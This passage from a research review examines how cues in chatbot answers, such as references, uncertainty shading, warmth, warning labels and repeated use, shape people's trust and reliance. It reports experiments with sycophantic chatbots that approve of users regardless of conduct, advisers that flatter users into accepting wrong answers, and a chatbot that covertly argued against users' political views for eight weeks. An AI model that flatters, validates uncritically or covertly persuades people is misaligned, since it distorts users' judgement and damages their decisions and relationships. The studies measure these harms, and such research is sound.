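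References also raised trust in answers about police oversight and jobs lost to AI, but had no clear effect for answers about gun control, immigration, taxes, healthcare, vaccines or climate change. Perhaps people already had firm views on some of these subjects, though Li and Aral did not test that.

Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, compared how good sourcing and other appealing features of an answer affect trust. They used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds relevant documents and writes its answer from them. For each of 30 queries, they prepared a better answer, based on relevant passages that covered the question well, and a weaker one, which either covered a single aspect or was generated without any documents. Participants chose which answer they trusted more, then chose again after seeing the same pair with explanations of each answer's strengths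 or shortcomings.

People picked the better answer in 84 of 300 judgements without explanations and in 165 with them. In the remaining judgements, they preferred the weaker answer or trusted both equally. Their comments suggest that they often favoured an answer because it was clearer, gave specific examples or offered practical advice. Some dismissed sources as irrelevant to a subjective question, such as which Marvel film is best.

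The explanations made the choice fairly easy. One almost identified the weaker answer by stating that it had "no traceable origin". Even so, people failed to pick the better answer in 135 of the 300 judgements. "Better" mostly meant better sourced or more complete, so some people who chose the other answer may have had good reasons. The 300 judgements also came from only 21 people, six of whom supplied 180 of them. Łajewska and Balog did not vary clarity or detail separately, so the evidence that these qualities matter more than good sourcing comes from people's accounts of their own choices.

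### Marks of doubt beside links and a search box

Li and Aral's coloured marks are a visual hedge. Green marked statements supported by a valid reference, and orange marked statements for which Li and Aral had found conflicting evidence online. Each participant in this group saw some answers with both colours and others with only orange. Trust was 0.34 points lower and willingness to share 0.49 points lower for answers with only orange than for answers with both colours.

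Li and Aral write that the marks lower trust whether they show high or low confidence, but their averages suggest a narrower effect. If the two versions were about equally common, orange alone lowered trust by about 0.33 points compared with the unmarked answer, and the two colours together had almost no effect. People seem to have reacted much more to a page of warning colour than to an AI displaying its confidence.

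The same arithmetic changes the result for social feedback. The average effect was close to zero because it combined high percentages of satisfied users, which raised trust, with low ones, which reduced it. Trust differed by 0.21 points between the two. A high percentage therefore raised trust by roughly 0.12 points, about as much as references did, although the computer chose the percentage at random.

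The experiment ranks these cues but never showed them together on one page. The answers with coloured marks had no references, so we can't tell whether an orange mark would matter as much beside a link to a respected source. People also spent about five seconds less on each page with marks, out of roughly 50 seconds. In Kim and colleagues' study of hedged medical answers, doubt led people to search the web. Li and Aral, however, paid a fixed fee and asked only for ratings, so their participants had little reason to investigate a doubtful statement and could simply rate it lower.

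Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave people both a reason and the means to investigate. They asked 192 people eight hard medical questions with yes-or-no answers, following Kim and colleagues' design. Each question came with a prepared answer from GPT-4o-mini that included links, and with a Google search panel. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no sign of uncertainty, and the others saw it in one of three forms:

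- a single percentage with a bar, for the whole answer
- a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage (the relation level)
- red shading behind individual words, darker where the model had been less certain of its choice of word

| Uncertainty shown for | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Discrimination (points) | Own answers correct | Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) |
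|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 | 65.7% | 3.58 |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 | 61.7% | 3.50 |
| Each relation | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 | 64.6% | 3.44 |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 | 64.8% | 3.62 |

Shading individual words raised overall agreement from 67.4 to 73.0 per cent. Agreement rose by about six points for both right and wrong answers, so people became more accepting without getting better at telling the two apart. This may be because most words had little or no shading and so looked safe. In the puzzle study described earlier, people also accepted wrong moves slightly more often when a hedge was missing.

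The diagram did not change agreement, but people who saw it did less outside checking before answering. They clicked links 0.32 times per question on average, compared with 0.56 times without any uncertainty display, and searched the web 0.25 times, compared with 0.34. They were also less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a form of checking and felt less need to look elsewhere. Their answers were not noticeably worse, probably because outside checking did not help much with these questions. One participant who reported verifying everything carefully got only half of them right.

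No display significantly improved accuracy, or significantly changed people's confidence in the AI's answers or their trust ratings at the end. A study that relied on those ratings would have missed both the extra agreement and the reduced checking.

Each level of detail had its own visual format, so the experiment can't separate the effect of marking words from that of red shading, or the effect of showing relations from that of using a diagram. The evidence for some of the shifts is also modest. The researchers compared three displays with the plain answer on about ten outcomes, and the rise in agreement was only just significant with 48 people per group. The whole-answer percentage seems to have made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

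### Warmth and the decision to check

A warm manner might make people feel no need to check a chatbot's answers. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested this with 199 people who answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals first recognised themselves in a mirror. The chatbot, based on GPT-4.1, had already answered each question, and half of the answers each person saw were wrong. People earned £0.10 for each question they answered. They could talk to the chatbot, press a button that opened Google, or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

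The neutral chatbot wrote the original answers, and the researchers had the warm one rewrite them. Each warm answer opened with "Amazing question!", added emojis and emotional words, and closed with an offer to explore the topic further. The warm answers were therefore longer and more complimentary as well as friendlier. People rated their warmth 5.66 out of 7, compared with 4.78 for the neutral answers, so even the control seemed fairly warm.

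When the chatbot was wrong, the odds of agreeing with it were about twice as high for the warm version (p = 0.03), which Yazan and colleagues stress as evidence of over-reliance. But the warm version raised the odds by nearly as much when the chatbot was right (p = 0.057), so the results don't suggest that warmth works specifically on wrong answers. As with the shaded words, people seem to have become more accepting in general. The combined effect was smaller and not significant (p = 0.08), so the evidence that warmth raises agreement at all is only suggestive.

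Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked the chatbot's answers, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial effect. People were also not detectably more likely to visit an ordinary website when the chatbot's answer was wrong, which is when checking would have helped most.

Personal habit mattered far more. Eighty-two people visited ordinary websites for all six questions, 63 for none, and only 54 for some. In the researchers' model, differences between people accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation that the measured factors left unexplained, and differences between questions accounted for almost none.

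Trust in chatbots was the strongest predictor of checking. For each standard deviation increase in trust, the odds of visiting an ordinary website were about 15 times lower. Yazan and colleagues interpret this as the influence of trust that people had before the task. However, they measured trust after the task, so some people may have reported more trust because they had just accepted six answers without finding a mistake. The models of agreement have a similar weakness because they adjust for ratings that people gave after seeing the warm or neutral answer, and warmth could have altered those ratings.

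People who checked with another AI tool were more often right, but those who visited more ordinary websites were not. The researchers had chosen questions on which web sources conflict and easily mislead, and people decided for themselves which tools to use, so this is weak evidence on whether AI tools are better for checking in general. It does show that a search button protects people only if they use it and the results are reliable.

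### Features that people notice but that do not raise trust

In the experiments above, the answer was the main thing on the screen. When an assistant is built into a website, users divide their attention between it and the page. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, tested such an assistant in July 2026 with 270 American Reddit users. Participants logged in to Reddit and installed a browser extension, which opened a post about COVID-19 vaccines with an "AI Assistant" panel beside it. The extension had replaced the page with a prepared version, which participants believed was live. ChatGPT had written the post and comments, and the assistant's output was also fixed in advance. Everyone saw the same post, comments, usernames and scores.

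The researchers varied whether the panel's assistant performed one function (a summary) or three (a summary, topic tags and a fact-check), and whether it included a short passage explaining why it had produced its output. Of the participants who saw three functions, 96 per cent later said there had been more than one, and 75 per cent of those who saw the explanation remembered it.

Showing three functions raised ratings of the assistant's versatility by about 0.8 standard deviations. After correction for multiple tests, it did not significantly affect how intelligent or humanlike the assistant seemed, or trust in its ability, integrity or benevolence. The explanation did not significantly affect any of these outcomes. Li and Aral's explanation of AI search also left average trust unchanged, although it listed both strengths and limitations.

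Mao and colleagues also found that people who considered the assistant versatile tended to consider it intelligent, and that people who considered it intelligent trusted it more. In the randomised comparison, however, adding functions did not reliably raise either perceived intelligence or trust. The experiment therefore gives little support for adding functions to win trust, though the correlations alone might have suggested it.

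The researchers planned their sample to detect effects of about half a standard deviation. Three functions raised trust in the assistant's ability by an estimated fifth of a standard deviation, which a sample of this size could easily miss. Every version included the Reddit page, so the experiment can't show whether the surrounding post and comments weakened the effect. It also did not measure whether people relied on the summary or the fact-check.

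### Warnings about the chatbot itself

Users weigh a warning against everything the chatbot says. If they read in a banner above the conversation that the chatbot tends to agree with them, they have a reason to discount its approval. Legislators have considered such labels, including in bills on companion chatbots in California and New York.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested three labels with 2,610 people. As in Cheng and colleagues' live chat, each participant discussed a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to approve of their conduct. One group saw no label, and the others saw one in a banner that stayed above the chat. The mildest label read "This chatbot is AI, not human." Another warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the strongest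 added that this harms people's relationships and well-being.

The table gives each label's standardised effect (d) compared with no label.

| Outcome | AI label | Sycophancy warning | Warning plus harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust | No clear change | −0.18* | −0.16* |
| Trust in performance | No clear change | −0.11* | −0.11* |
| Perceived objectivity | No clear change | −0.11* | −0.11* |
| Likelihood of returning | No clear change | −0.15* | −0.11* |
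| Belief that they were in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Intention to repair the relationship | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

An asterisk marks a significant difference. With either of the two explicit warnings, people trusted the chatbot a little less and were somewhat less inclined to use it again. The warnings had no reliable effect on how people judged their own conduct or what they intended to do about it. The plain AI label had no detectable effect.

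The warnings' effects on opinion and influence differ less than the paper's title implies. The strongest warning reduced trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 and people's belief that they were in the right by 0.09, and the small difference between those figures could be chance. Before collecting data, the researchers decided to count an effect as negligible only if the confidence interval ruled out an improvement of 0.15 or more. For the belief in being right, the intervals for both explicit warnings extend to improvements of about 0.2, so the effects did not meet that standard and a small benefit remains possible.

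Even so, any benefit would be small compared with the problem. In live chats run by Cheng and colleagues, the chatbot's approval raised people's belief that they were right by about 0.6 standard deviations and their trust by about 0.3. Measured against those effects, the explicit warnings offset between a third and three fifths of the increase in trust, but only about a seventh of the increase in people's belief that they were right. The comparison is rough because it combines two studies, and the warning experiment did not include a non-sycophantic chatbot.

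Ye, Kraut and Rathje (2026) pooled data from 3,982 participants and also found that warnings changed people's opinions of a chatbot more than they reduced its influence. Ibrahim and colleagues cite similar work by Marvel and Ju (2026), in which warning labels did not stop a sycophantic AI from making people overconfident in political discussions.

The warnings may have done so little for several reasons. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people often accept that a bias affects others while doubting that it affects them. The labels also did not change people's ratings of how understood, validated and cared for they felt, and the chatbot's influence may depend partly on those feelings. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite earlier research on people, which found that flattery can affect behaviour even when the recipient recognises it as insincere.

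Another, simpler problem is that the banner is the same whether the user behaved well or badly. Like a decorative hedge, it tells users that approval may be worthless but doesn't help them work out when it is. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* found that hedges helped when they appeared only on wrong messages, whereas a permanent banner appears on every message. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) describes a similar limit in a mathematical model, where knowing about sycophancy helps users but is "not a complete cure".

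A label shown only when the chatbot's agreement was doubtful might work better, but the system would have to recognise those cases. If it could, changing the answer might be better than labelling it. Ibrahim and colleagues favour changing the answer, for example by having models offer several perspectives or ask questions before they validate anything.

### Trust scores as a measure of influence

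Researchers often use trust questionnaires to estimate influence, reasonably assuming that people follow advisers they trust. Trust and influence do tend to go together across individuals. In Yazan and colleagues' study, people who trusted chatbots more agreed more often with the one they were using. But to judge a design or a warning, researchers need to know whether changing trust also changes influence. Medical researchers face the same problem with blood tests. A result may predict who falls ill, yet a drug that improves it may not prevent any illness.

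The experiments with added cues give reason to doubt that trust ratings can be used to measure influence. Influence can change while trust stays the same, as when shaded words raised agreement and diagrams reduced checking. Trust can also fall while influence hardly changes, as with the warnings. Li and Aral report that trust predicts behaviour, because people who trusted an answer more clicked more and spent less time on the page. But trust accounted for only about 0.1 per cent of the variation in either, so a person's trust score is almost no help in predicting what they did.

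The warnings alone can't show whether trust affects influence, because they changed trust so little. If a fall of one standard deviation in trust reduced influence by 0.4, a warning that lowered trust by 0.15 standard deviations would reduce influence by only 0.06, too little to detect even in a study of 2,610 people.

The label experiment by Cheng and colleagues is a stronger test because it changed trust more. Believing that a person had written the advice raised trust in the adviser's integrity by more than a point, but it made no significant difference to how much the advice changed people's view of the conflict.

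Trust ratings may still help predict which chatbot people will choose, because the warnings that lowered trust also lowered people's stated likelihood of returning. This can matter a great deal, since a chatbot can't influence people who have stopped using it. But a warning that lowers trust ratings may still fail to protect people who keep using the chatbot, and a new display may do harm even if ratings stay stable.

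To measure influence, researchers need to record what people think or do. For factual questions, the usual measures of calibrated reliance do this, especially if researchers also record whether people check the answers. Personal advice can't be scored against a correct answer, so the best available measures are how people judge the conflict themselves and, where researchers can follow up, whether they apologise.

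## Experiments over repeated use

People often use the same chatbot for months, and their first impression of it can change. They may learn how often it is right, get used to its manner, or come to depend on it. Experiments that end after one answer or one chat can't detect these changes, so researchers have run two kinds of longer experiment. In one, people take advice from the same AI over many rounds in a single session, often learning the right answer after each round. In the other, they talk to an assigned chatbot for several weeks.

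### Five rounds with the same adviser

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), by Jones, Wong and colleagues, reports four experiments testing whether people stop following an AI that keeps giving them wrong answers. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, such as whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. They rated their confidence in each answer, then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each and answered again. The adviser was usually a language model (GPT-4.5 in three experiments, GPT-5 in the fourth) instructed to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could.

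The first four rounds gave the adviser a track record. It argued for the right answer in all four rounds, two of them, or none, depending on the group. In every group it agreed with the participant's first answer twice and disagreed twice, so how often it agreed did not indicate how accurate it was. In the fifth round it always disagreed, and the researchers counted how many participants switched to its answer. As feedback, some participants saw the right answer after each round.

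| Experiment | Adviser | Feedback | Switched, adviser always right before | Switched, half right before | Switched, always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | AI conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | AI conversation | Yes | 67% | | 21% |
| 3 | AI conversation | No | 38% | | 48% |
| 3 | One-line hint | Yes | 25% | | 6% |
| 3 | One-line hint | No | 19% | | 16% |
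| 4 | AI conversation | Yes | 90% | 55% | |
| 4 | Another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | |

In the first two experiments, the last question was one the participant had felt very unsure about, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40 per cent of people would have switched by chance. The third experiment used the question each person had been surest of and had answered correctly, which lowered that estimate to below 3 per cent.

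People followed a reliable adviser far more than an unreliable one when they got feedback, but the adviser's record had no detectable effect when they didn't. In the third experiment, people even followed the always-wrong adviser more often than the always-right one, 48 per cent against 38, though that gap could be due to chance.

In the third experiment, 67 per cent of the people who got feedback on an accurate adviser gave up a correct answer in the last round, where the adviser was wrong whatever its record. They had started out about 95 per cent sure of that answer, but they had reason to defer because the adviser had been right four times out of four, twice against their own view. Only 38 per cent of people who had the same adviser and no feedback gave in. Feedback taught people how good the adviser was in general, not how to judge a particular answer, and so made them more likely to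 follow its first mistake.

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and is lost rather than gained. Reliance did start high in the fourth experiment, where 83 per cent of people whose AI adviser disagreed with them in the first round took its answer, before it had any record. But the third experiment shows a gain as well as a loss. Compared with no feedback, feedback raised the share of people following the always-right adviser by 29 percentage points and lowered the share following the always-wrong one by 27. With about 50 people in each group, neither difference is likely to be due to chance. The gain may be visible in this experiment because people were defending answers they felt sure of. In the second experiment, nine in ten people followed the adviser without any feedback, so a good record could add little.

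People did resist some false claims without help. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first round of the second experiment, they accepted 88 per cent of its true claims and 54 per cent of its false ones. By the last round, though, they had as much trust in an adviser whose false claims they had often rejected as in one that had always been right. Resistance depended on how confident they were. Across all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that arguing for the truth gave an AI adviser an advantage of about 17 points when the participant was 90 per cent confident, and about 1 point when the participant was 50 per cent confident. People usually consult a chatbot about things they are unsure of, which is where their resistance was weakest.

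People's questionnaire answers sometimes reflected an adviser's accuracy when their behaviour did not. Without feedback, people in the second experiment thought the always-right adviser was wrong less often than the always-wrong one (3.0 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed both equally. With feedback, people in the first experiment rated the always-wrong adviser's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, but 61 per cent still took its advice on a question they were unsure about.

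### Hints and human advisers

An adviser with a good record might persuade people because they have built a relationship with it over several conversations, or because they have learned that its answers are usually right. To separate these explanations, the third experiment gave half of its participants a one-line message instead of a conversation. The message named the answer the AI recommended and gave no reasons.

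Conversations were much more persuasive than hints, with 42 per cent of people switching overall against 17 per cent, but a good record made hints more persuasive too. Jones and colleagues found no significant difference between the two formats in how much the record mattered. They suggest that people treat the adviser's word as a cue and learn how reliable it is, as in the lens model. On this account, conversation makes any claim more persuasive, whatever the AI's record.

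The test compares odds, and on that scale the two effects are fairly similar. A good record multiplied the odds of switching by roughly eight in conversations and five for hints. In percentage points, the effect was 46 for conversations and 19 for hints, so the record changed far more people's answers when they could talk to the adviser. A secondary analysis of changes in confidence also found a larger effect in conversation, but the difference was only just significant. The experiment doesn't rule out that talking helps an AI build trust, but people can clearly learn whom to follow without conversation.

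The fourth experiment compared the AI with human advisers, who were other participants required to argue for an assigned answer whether or not they believed it. Across all rounds, people ended up agreeing with the AI's assigned answer 83 per cent of the time and with the human adviser's 65 per cent. A perfect record greatly increased agreement with the AI but hardly affected agreement with the human advisers.

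The experiment did not test whether people prefer AI to human advice as such. The instructions called both "an advisor", though most people talking to the AI guessed what it was, while those talking to a person were about evenly split. The human advisers were amateurs who had seen the questions only once. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's, and they made false statements in 35 per cent of the conversations in which they were defending a true answer, against 5 per cent for the AI. A human expert with a good record might have gained as much from that record as the AI did. People seemed better at telling the human advisers' true claims from their false ones. In the last round they accepted 65 per cent of the true claims and 33 per cent of the false ones, against 78 and 63 per cent for the AI, though this difference between the human advisers and the AI could be due to chance.

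### What flattery in the transcripts can show

Jones and colleagues also had a language model label 3,563 conversations for 14 features, including flattery, appeals to authority and false statements. They then examined how each feature related to whether an AI adviser persuaded someone who had initially disagreed.

Flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with success. With the other features held constant, conversations containing flattery had 1.83 times the odds of ending in agreement of those without it. If the association were causal, an adviser that would otherwise persuade half of its listeners would persuade about 65 per cent with flattery.

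The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so the causation could run the other way. An AI might well write "Exactly, great reasoning!" because it has just persuaded the user. Another result suggests that users' reactions do shape what the AI writes. When the researchers examined each feature alone, acknowledging the user's view, as in "I get why you'd think that, but", was associated with much lower odds of success. Stubborn users probably prompt more of these acknowledgements, since courtesy is unlikely to put people off that much.

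To reduce the problem, Jones and colleagues analysed only the adviser's first message, adjusting for the length and type of the user's opening message and any disagreement in it. Flattery was then the only tactic associated with success, with an odds ratio of 2.49. This analysis excludes flattery that rewards a change of mind, but the labels can miss doubt or friendliness in the user's opening message. As the researchers acknowledge, an experiment that assigned flattery at random would show whether it causes success. Flattery was clearly not essential to success, because GPT-5 was still very persuasive in the fourth experiment despite flattering in only 8 per cent of conversations, against 40 per cent for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

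### Sixty rounds of bets

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) tested how people respond when an AI misleads them and then behaves well again. Participants saw 60 answers from a simulated AI, each with a confidence percentage. The questions were fictional, so nobody could know or look up the answers. For each one, participants decided whether the AI was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision, and then learned the outcome.

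In the control group, the AI's confidence was a useful guide throughout, ranging from 45 to 85 per cent when the AI was right and from 20 to 55 per cent when it was wrong. Another group saw ten answers of this kind, then five wrong answers with confidence of 70 per cent or more, and then 45 ordinary ones. After the misleading answers, this group bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 in the control group, and judged the AI correctly 78 per cent of the time, compared with 89. Five right answers with very low confidence harmed people's bets less.

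A further experiment varied the number of confidently wrong answers.

| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Winnings after the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 207¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 188¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 193¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 158¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 147¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 118¢ |

Bets fell with the first few errors, then levelled off, and had barely recovered by the end of the session even though the confidence figure was reliable again. When the misleading answers were all about mathematics or all about trivia, bets on the other subject also fell, by a little over half as much.

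Dhuliawala and colleagues use the bet to measure trust in the AI, but people bet on their own verdict, so someone certain that the AI was wrong could also bet 10 cents. A lower bet therefore shows that people were less confident in their ability to interpret the confidence figure, which is close to losing trust in a hedge. The AI was also a random process that gave no arguments, and people learned the outcome every time. With Jones and colleagues' advisers, a fluent argument could still persuade people after four wrong answers in a row, and without feedback the errors had no lasting effect.

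### Three weeks of agreement

A chatbot that sides with users in a family quarrel rarely faces this kind of correction, so any change over time would have to come from the users' own experience. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* looked for such changes in five studies with 3,075 people and 12,766 conversations. The sycophantic and neutral versions both used GPT-4o, but a second pass removed the model's usual affirming language from the neutral replies.

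In the first of three short preliminary studies, 228 people rated the kinds of support they wanted from an AI or from someone close to them. They wanted much more emotional support and encouragement from people than from AI. In the second, 391 people discussed a personal situation with one of the two chatbots. They rated the sycophantic one higher for emotional support (d = 0.54) and validation (d = 0.73), but not for practical information. In the third, 592 people had such a chat and then imagined discussing the same problem with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to be understood (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26).

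The fourth study followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Some used no chatbot, and the others had 12 conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging one. The chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations. The table compares the sycophantic version with the neutral one.

| Outcome | Difference with the sycophantic AI |
|---|---|
| Preference for close others over the AI as a source of advice | 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale (d = 0.19) |
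| Satisfaction with real-life social interactions | 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 (d = 0.20) |
| Time spent with other people | No clear difference |
| Feeling understood by other people | No clear difference |
| Intellectual humility | No clear difference |
| Rating oneself above the average person | No clear difference |

People also felt more understood by the sycophantic chatbot, found it more helpful, and had stronger intentions of acting on its advice.

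Most of these effects changed little over the three weeks. The shift towards the AI as a source of advice appeared early and lasted throughout. Ratings of mood and certainty stayed flat or fell slightly. But participants' sense of being understood by the AI rose with both the neutral and the sycophantic chatbots, and more steeply with the sycophantic one.

Three weeks of flattery did not produce some of the harms people might expect. People who used the sycophantic chatbot were no more certain of their views than those who used the neutral one, though they were more certain than those who used the challenging one. As in the single conversations, the results depend heavily on which chatbot is the comparison.

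The drop in social satisfaction was small, and the researchers had planned that measure as exploratory. They suggest that people became less satisfied because the chatbot made them feel almost as understood as the people in their lives did. This explanation rests on a mediation analysis, and the trial did not randomise how understood people felt. The researchers also chose conversation topics in which users were considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that uncritical approval would matter. Ordinary use also includes requests about things like recipes and spreadsheets, so the average effect there could be smaller.

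In the fifth study, 500 people tried all three styles, without labels and in random order, and chose the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The sycophantic version was the choice of 54.6 per cent, compared with the third expected from an even split. These people were more likely than the others to say they chose their version because it understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging version to say it was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely to say its advice was useful. People who chose the challenging version more often said it gave the most objective advice.

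Each of those trial conversations lasted only three turns, so the choice measures first impressions. People may prefer a different style after twenty sessions.

### Five doses over a month

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) measured that change directly for a property related to flattery: how far a chatbot seeks a relationship with the user. The researchers varied this through humour, simulated emotion, claims of personal experience and signs of interest in the bond. In the main trial, 1,996 British adults talked to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional and personal matters, and half public policy.

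The researchers set the strength by activation steering, adding a multiple λ of the steering direction *v* to the internal states of an open model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters:

new state = old state + λ*v*

With λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. Positive values make it warmer and more sociable, and negative values make it colder and more formal. The trial used λ values of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. In an earlier test with 297 people, the replies seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, with little loss of coherence. Steering also held up better than a prompt when a user asked the chatbot to change its manner.

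By testing several strengths of a property, researchers can draw a dose-response curve, which shows how the outcome changes as the property gets stronger. As an invented example, suppose people's ratings out of 100 follow 60 + 4λ − 4λ², where λ is the property's strength.

| λ | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 52 | 57 | 60 | 61 | 60 |

The measured effect of warmth depends on which versions a study compares. A study comparing only λ = −1 with λ = 1 would find that warmth adds 8 points, one comparing 0 with 1 would find no effect, and one comparing 0.5 with 1 would find that warmth subtracts a point.

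Engagement, attachment, seeing the AI as a friend and wanting AI companionship in future all peaked at λ = 0.5 among the levels tested, and were lower with the strongest version. Kirk and colleagues also scored replies from 100 commercial and open models and estimate that the median model released in 2025 sat at about λ = 0.28. This fits the suggestion from single-conversation studies that developers have already brought chatbots close to the point where more warmth or flattery brings no further gain. The location of the peak is approximate because the trial tested no versions between 0 and 0.5 or between 0.5 and 1.

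Over a month of repeated ratings, the effects of a warm manner changed in different directions. The table compares versions with positive λ to versions with negative λ, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Average difference | Change during the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 | Advantage shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2, no clear difference | Stable |
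| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, faster with the warmer versions |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, faster with the warmer versions |

The advantage in engagement shrank because people tired of the warm versions about as fast as their liking for the cold ones grew. An experiment that stopped after the first day would have overstated the lasting advantage almost threefold. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers who train models on ratings of single interactions risk the same mistake.

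Attachment, by contrast, increased. The rise in sadness came mainly from the last week, when people were about to lose their daily chats, so it may partly reflect the end of the study. But people who had used the warmer versions for a month were also 5.8 points more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future. In a parallel study of 1,506 other people who each had just one conversation, the AI's manner made no clear difference to this intention a month later (1.3 points). Kirk and colleagues didn't assign people at random between the two studies, so the comparison is suggestive. A month of warm conversations brought no detectable improvement in emotional or social health.

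Feeling understood fell over time in Kirk and colleagues' trial but rose in the three-week study of sycophancy. The studies used different models and questions, and half of the people in Kirk and colleagues' trial were debating policy. The effects of warmth and agreement may also change differently with repeated use. Simulated emotion could become repetitive, whereas a chatbot that takes the user's side can agree with something new every day. No trial has yet varied warmth and agreement separately for weeks.

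The steering trial can't separate them either, because steering towards relationship-seeking also made the model more sycophantic. In tests without human users, average sycophancy scores rose from 37 per cent at λ = −1.5 to 89 per cent at λ = 1.5. The trial also didn't measure trust in the sense of believing that the AI is accurate. The closest measure was the helpfulness ratings, which did not change. Self-reported reliance, which combined wanting to discuss problems with the AI and acting on what it had said, was 2.7 points higher with the warmer versions. The subject of the conversations had more influence, with reliance 8.6 points higher among people who discussed personal matters, a gap that widened during the month.

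### Covert persuasion and dilution

In all of these trials, the researchers told people what kind of conversation to have, and usually when. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) let users decide. They assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second had an unmodified chatbot, and the third had the unmodified chatbot followed by a single openly persuasive conversation.

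Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger of AI, because they make people sit through a persuasive conversation and a chatbot can't force users to do that.

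One explanation for the gap is dilution, meaning that the covert arguments were persuasive but reached people too seldom to change the average much. If they were as persuasive as the open conversation, reaching 9 per cent of users would have been enough to produce the result, since 0.09 × 0.36 is about 0.03. The same average could also arise if every user had met a few weak arguments, or if stronger ones had worn off before the final survey. If the arguments do work on the few people who raise a subject, the chatbot could still influence someone who asks it about that subject every day.

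Fading alone is unlikely to explain the gap. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36 to 42 per cent of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o about British politics remained a month later. If the effect of Velez and colleagues' open conversation faded at that rate, it would still be about 0.14 standard deviations after a month, four times the effect of eight weeks of covert argument.

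Both experiments measured political opinion, so they don't show whether people came to trust the chatbot more or less. The dilution in the field experiment also doesn't carry over directly to flattery or hedging. A chatbot can covertly argue about economic policy only once the user mentions the economy, but it can compliment the user or take their side in almost any conversation, so users are likely to encounter flattery far more often. Hedging falls between the two in frequency, since a well-calibrated chatbot would hedge only when it was uncertain.

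## Ratings and conversation records from real use

In the studies described so far, researchers chose which chatbot people talked to or which answers they read. Outside a study, people bring their own questions, for their own reasons, to whichever chatbot they use, and they see every cue on the screen. The organisations that run chatbots store these users' votes, thumbs-up ratings and conversations. But researchers did not control how the answers differed, so a longer or more flattering answer will usually differ from a shorter or blunter one in other ways too.

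### Votes between anonymous answers

In a chatbot arena, a user types a question, two anonymous models answer it side by side, and the user votes for the answer they prefer. Researchers turn the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength, β, and predicts each vote from the difference between two strengths. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the organisers of Chatbot Arena, faced with a surprisingly high rank for GPT-4o-mini and a low one for Claude, added the length and formatting of the two answers to the model:

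log odds that A beats B = (β_A − β_B) + Σ γ_f × Δ_f

Δ_f is how much more of feature *f* (such as bold text) A's answer has than B's, in standard deviations, and γ_f is that feature's coefficient. The regression estimates all the β and γ values together. Ranking the chatbots by these β values gives a style-controlled ranking.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, fitted this kind of model to about 137,000 French-language votes from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government runs. The votes covered 116 chatbots. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19 per cent higher odds of winning (γ = 0.174). That would raise a chatbot's expected share of votes from 50 to 54 per cent against an equally strong rival, and from 70 to between 73 and 74 per cent against a weaker one.

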